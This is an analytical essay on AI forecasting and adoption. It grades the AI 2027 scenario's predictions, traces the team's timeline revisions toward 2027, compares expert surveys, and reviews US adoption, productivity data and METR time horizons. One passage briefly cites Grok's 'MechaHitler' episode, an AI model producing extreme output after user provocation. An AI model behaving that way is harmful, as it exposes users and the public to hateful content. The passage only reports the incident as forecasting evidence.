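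The AI Futures Project instead estimates the pace of progress relative to its scenario, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In February 2026 the team estimated a pace of about 0.65, based on its quantitative predictions for 2025. In the scenario, *takeoff*, the rapid climb from automated coding to superintelligence, begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 32. Dividing these by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, which would put takeoff between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

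The individual results varied widely around the average. *AI 2027* predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

The forecast for one measure received two different grades. The evaluation organisation METR estimates *time horizons*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The 80% horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the forecasting team's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the team had published, which contained an error. Someone who had seen only the graph could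 fairly say the forecast was well off.

The overall figure also depends on how the team weighted its predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The team instead grouped the predictions into categories first, so that computing power counted for less, and got between 58% and 66%. If all seven computing predictions had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have averaged 53% to produce the mean of 75%. The team's choice is reasonable, since computing power matters mainly for the abilities it produces, and those can be measured directly.

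In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. The world may have moved closer to the scenario, but the increase does not show that progress sped up by the same amount, because the team had removed old predictions before the new grading. These included the benchmark scores for mid-2025, among them the poor result on SWE-bench Verified.

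In its August grading, the team reported that its largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. It also judged that the events of one chapter, in which China merges its AI projects and concentrates its computing power, had not happened by mid-2026.

### When forecasters grade themselves

Forecasters who grade their own predictions choose the weights, and they also decide which sentences count as predictions and how to read them. *AI 2027* said that by late 2025 models in real use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode looks like a clear counterexample. The AI Futures Project called it a potential one, because a footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke and users had partly provoked this episode. A critic could reasonably have marked the prediction wrong.

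The verdict that most qualitative predictions were on pace deserves less weight than the numbers. The team admits that the scenario's description of how companies train their models was already true when it was published. The team also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead among the top American companies was two months at most.

There is little sign that the team inflated its score. It published its resolutions in a spreadsheet and preferred the averaging method that made the scenario look worse. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, reached a more favorable result. It found events only about a month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The bigger problem is that the team both grades the scenario and uses the grade to revise its forecasts. A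 rival grading the same predictions might choose other measures, as someone did in November 2026.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about the work their staff give to AI. He calculated that, at an 80% success rate, *AI 2027* implied task lengths more than 100 times as long as either company's data showed. His comparison relies on conversions between different measures, but even a large conversion error would leave a wide gap. Critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies. The scenario looks only slightly too fast on benchmark-style tasks but much too fast on the everyday work of an AI company.

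### The forecast returns to 2027

The team moved its own dates later, then earlier. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced a new model with much longer timelines. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) partly reversed the change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* after coding agents improved faster than they had expected. The milestones differ slightly, so the table shows the direction of the changes better than their size.

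| Date | What the *AI 2027* team forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median year for strong AGI: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Median year for strong AGI: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035, Larsen 2033 |
| December 2025 | New model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
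| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates overall |
| November 2026 | Automation of AI research likely in 2027 |

The November change was the most abrupt. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

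A year earlier the team had agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor, though "only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. AI that can automate all white-collar work comes very close to the joint essay's definition of strong AGI. The two sides therefore now have the kind of near-term disagreement that the CSET workshop could not find in 2025, and much of it will be settled in a little over a year.

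The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which put this acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

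Less than three months earlier, even in its most aggressive forecast, the team had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. A surprise of that size is a reason both to expect earlier dates and to trust the model less. The team looked for the fault in its model but reached no firm conclusion. It then tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because much of the evidence, including staff estimates of how much AI helps them, comes from one company. Anthropic also had METR remove some of the evidence from the public report.

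Outsiders were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He also criticised people who needed METR's report to change their minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

### How other forecasts did

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It described large models that handle both text and images, as well as popular chatbots and AI assistants. Its social predictions were much less accurate. Kokotajlo expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to become powerful enough to divide the internet along ideological lines, which has not happened on that scale. The difference matters for *AI 2027* because its most alarming events depend on how companies, governments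 and AI systems would respond to new capabilities.

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting AGI by 2027. A scorecard from two years later rated three of its main claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Investment in AI had exceeded his expectations. The claim rated wrong was that open-source models would fade. Some readers objected that the very best models were still proprietary, as he had expected, so that rating depends on how broadly one reads his prediction. The two claims rated too early to judge were the most dramatic, an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

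A large survey avoids some of these problems because everyone answers the same questions, which are fixed beforehand. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
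|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
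| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks, but revenue was almost twice what they expected. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculated that even with the correct figure, the forecasters' growth rates would have given at most about $19 billion, which was still far too low. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

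Epoch AI briefly mentions the most useful result for comparing framings: people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, and the second did slightly better overall, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Predicting next year's test scores well was therefore little evidence that someone was right about the next decade.

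Forecasts for 2026 look worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, economists and superforecasters for detailed predictions. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that the panel's questions range from test scores to whether companies will say that AI has slowed their hiring. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared some of its forecasts with events.

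He had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. Models reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

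Todd concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected those leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Mathematics surprised people the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.

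Strong forecasters made the same error. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who finished third in the 2025 survey, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Within months a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* why her forecast now looked too low.

Todd's finding mostly concerns benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. He and most other forecasters also expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and they were right. His comparison includes only a few questions, many of which he had answered himself, so it cannot show that people underestimate AI in general. But in his results, capabilities advanced faster than almost anyone predicted while the wider economy changed slowly, which fits what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Revenue fits their view less well, because customers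 were paying far more for AI than even enthusiasts had predicted.

### What a graded timeline can test

Narayanan and Kapoor object that detailed scenarios mean little to people who don't share the worldview behind *AI 2027*. This objection has some force against the overall grade, because a pace of 65% or 75% assumes that the world is following the scenario's path more slowly. If AI took over nearly all coding but research still required human judgement, the scenario could keep earning good grades for years until events diverged from it. The AI Futures Project does check whether events are going in a different direction altogether, but high benchmark scores and revenue cannot rule out a bottleneck that nobody has reached yet.

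The objection is much weaker against the individual predictions. A forecast of $18 billion in revenue means the same thing to readers of any worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor signed dated predictions in the joint essay, so they evidently accept that some such statements are useful. The *AI 2027* team offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A normal-technology scenario could include, for example, the share of hospitals that will let AI prescribe drugs without supervision in 2028 and in 2030. Graders could then judge which of the two scenarios is closer to events, whereas the published gradings compare events with only one.

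Most of the graded predictions also concern matters on which the framings hardly differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how fast capabilities improve from how fast they transform the economy. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think the two will move together, while those who expect a rapid one think capabilities could advance quickly inside laboratories with little visible effect outside. *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" therefore both predict fast progress on benchmarks and slow change in the economy for the years before strong AGI.

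Timelines say even less about the new-species framing, because the date on which superintelligence arrives does not show what it wants.

The November forecast is a better test than anything in the earlier gradings. The *AI 2027* team gives a 35% to 65% chance, with a midpoint of 50%, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor have given no figure, but someone with their view might say 2%. If such AI arrives and companies put it to use, the likelihood ratio is 25 to 1 in favour of the *AI 2027* view. If it does not arrive, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.5, or about 2 to 1, in favour of the normal-technology view. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be evidence against the team's forecast, but the same events could still happen in 2029 or 2030.

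Automating AI research would by itself be a less decisive test, because Narayanan now thinks self-improvement is achievable in the laboratory and disputes only its consequences. The forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but they are urging companies and governments to slow it. If that happens, the absence of such AI at the end of 2027 will be little evidence against either side.

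## How fast AI has been adopted

Published figures for AI adoption in the United States in 2026 range from about 5% to more than 60%, because they measure different things. The framings make claims about only some of them:

- Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that intensive use and reorganisation would take decades however quickly people gained access, and that high-stakes work would change most slowly.
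- If AI is a general-purpose technology, most industries should come to use it, and productivity gains should follow after a lag of unspecified length.
- The comparison with nuclear power stations implies steady adoption until a serious accident. The other nuclear comparisons imply little about civilian use. These are inferences.
- Among those who see AI as a new species, Hendrycks predicted that competition would push firms to give AI more decisions with less supervision.

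### Four things called adoption

"Adoption" can mean having access to AI, using it at all, using it intensively, or redesigning work around it. Factories did not gain much from electricity until they redesigned work around it.

Nearly anyone with an internet connection can use AI, since the leading chatbots have free versions. Use at work is harder to measure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, and about 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, used generative AI for their jobs. The third, a survey of senior leaders, implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, as TechInformed reports. The figures can all be right, because the Census Bureau counts a two-person shop and a large bank as one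 firm each, and a bank may have adopted AI although most of its staff never use it.

The Census series is the longest record of whether firms use AI at all, but it has two breaks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) traces the share of firms using AI from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The first break came in November 2025, when the Bureau broadened its question from AI in producing goods or services to AI in any business function. The share jumped to about 18%, and by early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The second break came on 19 October, when the Bureau, complying with an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence", which it explained was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new wording would affect the answers. In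 his chart of the earlier data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50.

A measure based on payments gives a much higher figure. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses in an index compiled by Ramp, a corporate card company, paid for AI in September 2026. The index covers Ramp's customers, so it may overstate use among American firms generally. It also misses free tools and AI features inside other software, which lowers the figure.

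Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily.

### How intensively people use it

The Real-Time Population Survey is the best source on how intensively people use AI because it has measured hours of use since 2024. The table combines data from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which both use this survey.

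| US adults aged 18–64 | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2026 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% | 39% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 39% |
| Share of work hours with AI assistance | 4.1% | 6.3% | 54% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 38% |

Assisted hours grew faster than the number of weekly users, so the average user relied on AI somewhat more. But new users accounted for roughly three quarters of the growth in hours.

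Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on the same survey, put the share of work hours at a lower 5.3% in August 2026. Either use dipped over the summer or the two series define the hours differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for August 2024, 0.5% to 3.5%, is also lower than the table's 4.1% for the same quarter. A bet on a threshold for work hours therefore needs to specify the series as well as the date.

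About 40.5% of workers use AI, and its use takes up 5.3% of all working hours, so the average user spends about 13% of the working week using it, or five hours out of forty. Senior executives use it much less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI but the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week.

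AI use is also incomplete within occupations. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did in only one out of six. The share did not exceed 70% for any single task. People who do nearly identical work differ widely in whether they use AI, so technical capability cannot be the only limit. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning is another, because workers who already use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others. If they are right, workers will use AI more as they gain experience, even if models don't improve.

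Evidence on redesign is the weakest of all. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits record high* (2026) reports that 21% of workers at organisations that use AI said it was fundamentally changing how they complete tasks. This figure reflects workers' impressions, and changing tasks falls far short of reorganising a firm. In the Census survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Gallup has found that employees adopt AI more readily where managers support it and the organisation builds it into its work, which suggests that buying licences is easier than getting employees to use AI.

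### Revenue

Spending on AI has grown much faster than hours of use. By Todd's count, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July 2026, more than three times the combined figure for those two companies and xAI at the end of 2025. Surveys of workers show no comparable surge.

One likely reason is that the surveys count people's time. A programmer who sets an agent to work overnight may report ten minutes of AI use, even though the agent's bill covers eight hours of computing. Survey hours therefore understate how heavily AI is used in the occupations where agents work best, and the gap will widen as agents take on longer tasks. Revenue, by contrast, overstates typical use, because it covers the whole world and a few heavy users can account for much of it.

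The total, $100 billion, is large for an industry this young, but it would be only about 0.3% of US output even if every dollar came from American customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that companies producing AI models already account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. It also reports that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

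### The dispute over speed

People who say AI has spread at unprecedented speed usually cite a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Facebook, Netflix or Spotify did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call this perhaps the most misleading picture in the debate. Social networks start slowly because they are of little use until people's friends join. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged a subscription fee. The chart also stops after two months, before anyone could have reorganised their work, and ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users.

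Their general reply is that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

That example partly undermines the argument it is meant to support. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began selecting them automatically. Most users had not been picking the better model from a menu, and OpenAI removed the need to choose in a single release. Habits and procedures inside a hospital will be harder to change, but some of what looks like slow diffusion may be the result of poor product design.

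The comparison with personal computers is a better argument that AI adoption has been unusually fast. About 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas PCs had reached 20% after three years. According to the Harvard University tracker, generative AI use at work reached about 44% in a third of the time PCs took, although the tracker's figure for August 2026 was 40.5%.

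Narayanan and Kapoor object in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that this ignores hours of use and the high price of a PC. They think it is "quite possible" that AI has spread much more slowly once these are counted, but they give no figures. The example below uses the real shares of users and assumed values for the rest.

| Per 100 adults | Generative AI after two years | PCs after three years |
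|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | 20 |
| Weekly hours per user (assumed) | 1 | 3 |
| Total weekly hours | 40 | 60 |
| Total weekly hours, divided by years since launch | 20 | 20 |
| The same, if free PCs would have had twice as many users (assumed) | 20 | 40 |

AI spread three times as fast as PCs when measured by users, with 20 new users a year against fewer than 7. When measured by hours, the two spread equally fast. Adjusting for price then puts PCs ahead by two to one. This adjustment accounts for people in the early 1980s who wanted a computer but could not afford one, and who were missing from the figures more because of price than because they were slow to change their habits.

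The result depends entirely on the assumptions. If PC owners had averaged one hour of use a week, AI would have stayed ahead even after the price adjustment, by 20 to about 13. Nobody on either side of the dispute has published comparable hours for early PCs, so the reversal remains a possibility, while the faster growth in the number of users has been measured.

In November 2026, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel argued instead that AI adoption so far had been completely normal, even boring. His talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, draws on sociologists such as Everett Rogers to describe adoption as a social process that depends first on the spread of information and then on learning. In his account, hype encourages people to experiment, influential early adopters demonstrate what is possible, and most others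 wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to explain. People who find it useless stop using it. Vinsel doesn't doubt that the tools work, and says historians already know they are useful for research.

His account fits the findings of Bick and colleagues on experience and learning, but it describes how people come to adopt a technology, not how quickly. The same sequence of hype, demonstration and imitation could take forty years or five, so adoption could follow the usual process and still be unusually fast. He also sets aside cases in which managers order their staff to use AI, where the managers are the real adopters. If such orders become common, use could rise well before workers find the tools worthwhile.

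Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it has mainly changed how adoption feels. Someone who wanted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while prices fell, but someone who hears of a new AI feature today can try it immediately and has to decide whether to bother.

### What users have produced with it

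AI's effects should appear first in software, but activity there can rise without an equal rise in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, per developer doubled, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. That rules out a flood of broken code, but developers may have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

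Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and persuade people to use it, so much of the extra code never became something customers wanted, at least during the period studied.

In other industries, executives are optimistic mainly about the future. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. For the next three, they predicted a 1.4% rise in productivity and a 0.7% cut in jobs. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. American executives gave more positive answers in *AI, Productivity,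 and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). They already saw gains, which they attributed more to new products and demand than to lower costs. The gains the researchers could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived.

The evidence from national statistics is more disputed. American productivity growth has picked up, but Carollo and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to factors that predate generative AI. The economist Jason Furman, who used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, with signs visible "if you squint" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). He calculates that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. By contrast, the Substack writer aleximas argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision in early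 2026 made AI's gains visible in the aggregate data.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI appeared, productivity in that sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector also has the highest adoption rate in Ramp's index. This suggests that AI may be raising productivity, but the evidence covers only one industry, which was already improving quickly before ChatGPT.

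In the survey of hours, the share of work time that AI saved rose by 0.6 percentage points between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If workers had turned every saved minute into extra output, this would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. An effect of that size is valuable, but ordinary revisions and the business cycle can easily hide it, which is why economists can disagree about the total. The time savings are also workers' own estimates, and workers may not spend all of the saved time working. The productivity J-curve, in which unmeasured reorganisation depresses the early figures, would make the effect even harder to see.

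### High-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor called the rate of adoption in consequential tasks a key metric, and the figures for health care seem at first to count against their view. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the share of businesses using AI rose faster in health care and social assistance, from 18.1% to 27.6%, than across all industries, from 17.3% to 24.6%.

The Census question covers any business function, however, so a clinic that uses AI to write appointment reminders counts the same as one that lets it choose a treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this problem, arguing that most work in high-risk fields is mundane and that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation restrain doctors in the rest. The task survey partly supports their argument. Bick and colleagues found the least use in personal services and in tasks that involve manual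 work or direct contact with people or equipment, and they note that some of this work concerns care or safety, where responsibility and liability may hold people back. But a chatbot is little help to a nurse lifting a patient, whatever the law says, so low use in such tasks is weak evidence that caution is the cause.

To settle the prediction, surveys would have to ask whether people check the AI's output before acting on it, and none of these do. Without that question, the prediction would remain untested even if 90% of doctors used AI. As Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, the civilian record so far shows no sign of hospitals or courts handing consequential decisions to AI on a large scale. Their prediction does not cover military AI, which armed forces already use to help choose targets.

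### Which framings the record favours

The record counts against the expectation that capable models would transform most office work within two or three years. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, AI assists with about one working hour in nineteen, and most executives see no effect on their firms. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between access and intensive use has held up well, but their suggestion that AI may be spreading more slowly than the PC has not, at least for the number of users. The growth in revenue is also hard to explain if customers are only experimenting.

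The breadth of AI use fits the general-purpose framing, since most occupations now include a sizeable minority of users. Evidence of gains is still concentrated in software and information, so there is better support for the framing's prediction of widespread use than for its prediction of widespread benefit. Baily, Byrne and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology and add that integrating such technologies has historically been "a protracted process".

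The adoption data does little to support or weaken the other two framings. The comparison with nuclear power stations implies that adoption would rise in the years before a serious accident, and it kept rising through 2026. Hendrycks's prediction is about how much firms supervise their AI, which adoption surveys do not measure.

The normal-technology and general-purpose framings are harder to tell apart, because both predict wide use and delayed gains. The illustrative threshold of 10% of working hours by the end of 2027 would not distinguish them. If AI-assisted hours keep growing as they have since 2024, they will reach about 8% or 9% by then, and a result on either side of 10% would be consistent with both framings.

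A productivity figure would be a better test, since the normal-technology view requires transformative effects to take decades and the definition of a general-purpose technology does not. One test would be whether US labour productivity grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2028 to 2030, roughly double its recent pace, with faster growth in most industries. Neither side has set this threshold, but someone might give that outcome a 2% chance under the normal-technology view and 10% under the general-purpose view. The likelihood ratio would then be 5 to 1 in favour of the general-purpose view if it happened. If it did not, the ratio would favour the normal-technology view by only about 1.1 to 1, because most people in both camps already expect slow gains by 2030.

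## Whether AI capabilities have advanced in jumps

AI's capabilities may have advanced quickly even if adoption has been slow, since a sudden advance in a laboratory could take years to reach offices. But every new model looks like a jump on the day of its release, so a claim that capabilities have jumped has to be checked against the earlier trend.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a project that looks for abrupt advances in the history of technology, measures a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. It calls a jump of more than 100 years a large discontinuity and one of more than ten years a moderate one, as Discover Magazine reported.

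Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) compares explosives by how many tree stumps a fixed weight could destroy: one in the year 800, a little over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later. Explosive power per unit of weight tripled in roughly 1,100 years, then rose about 3,000-fold in a decade. That rise is a little over seven triplings, which would have taken some 8,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a more careful estimate of about 7,000 years. It also reports no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so whether even this example counts as a jump depends on the measure.

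AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the jump from chemical to nuclear explosives to physics. Chemical and nuclear reactions release energy on very different scales, with nothing in between. AI has no obvious equivalent to this gap. Grace writes that some people still expect a jump in AI because a single insight can greatly improve software and people can use a new algorithm without building a factory.

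The framings' predictions about jumps in capability differ less than their reputations suggest. In the nuclear framing, only the weapon version depends on a jump, which would come only once AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI also expects a rapid rise beyond human level, but most versions of the new-species argument don't depend on one. The general-purpose framing allows any pace of improvement, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow social effects even if capabilities jump.

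### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the longest consistent record of what AI agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. It runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

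A horizon of two hours therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's page. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

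In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

log₂(27 / 1) ≈ 4.75 doublings

20 months / 4.75 ≈ 4.2 months per doubling

Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to 47 hours in 20 months. The difference between the two figures matters less than it seems to, because a calculation from two points is very sensitive to errors in either. METR has put the usual uncertainty from its choice of tasks at about a factor of two in either direction. If the true horizon in November was 54 hours, the same arithmetic gives a doubling every 3.5 months, and if it was 13.5 hours, every 5.3 months.

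The simple calculation also combines measurements from two task sets. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set, which METR needed because the old set had no task longer than 30 hours and gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. A smaller revision in January 2026 substantially changed the results for the same models. When METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

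The scale is least certain for long tasks. After the January revision, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times in the newest set are also mostly estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the older data with more realistic uncertainty about human times. Plausible systematic errors moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR overestimates every human time by half, for example, every horizon is too long by the same proportion and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only the longest tasks would change the growth rate, because newer models' horizons depend most on those tasks.

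Even with these uncertainties, the record looks more like a faster trend than a jump. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that pace, the 4.75 doublings that took 20 months would have taken 33, so AI gained about 13 months on the old trend, spread over nearly two years. AI Impacts' threshold for even a moderate discontinuity is ten years of progress at once. At the old pace that would be 17 doublings, enough to turn one hour into about 70 working years. This threshold, chosen for explosives and ships, is too demanding for a field that moves this fast, where gaining even a year or two at once would be remarkable.

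The closest thing to a jump came early in 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. On the old trend, that gain would have taken eight or nine months. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra's post on the result, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the true advance could have been negligible or very large. At the time, Cotra considered her forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year much too conservative, but it has since turned out to be fairly accurate.

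Nobody knows whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal gain in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. Without one, a measurement can show that one model is better than another but not that the improvement was unusually large. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found this problem in METR's own data. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth of 2023 and 2024, when models passed through that range, was therefore less impressive than it looked. This doesn't apply to the growth since March 2025, which all took place above 30 minutes.

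### Steep rises on single tests

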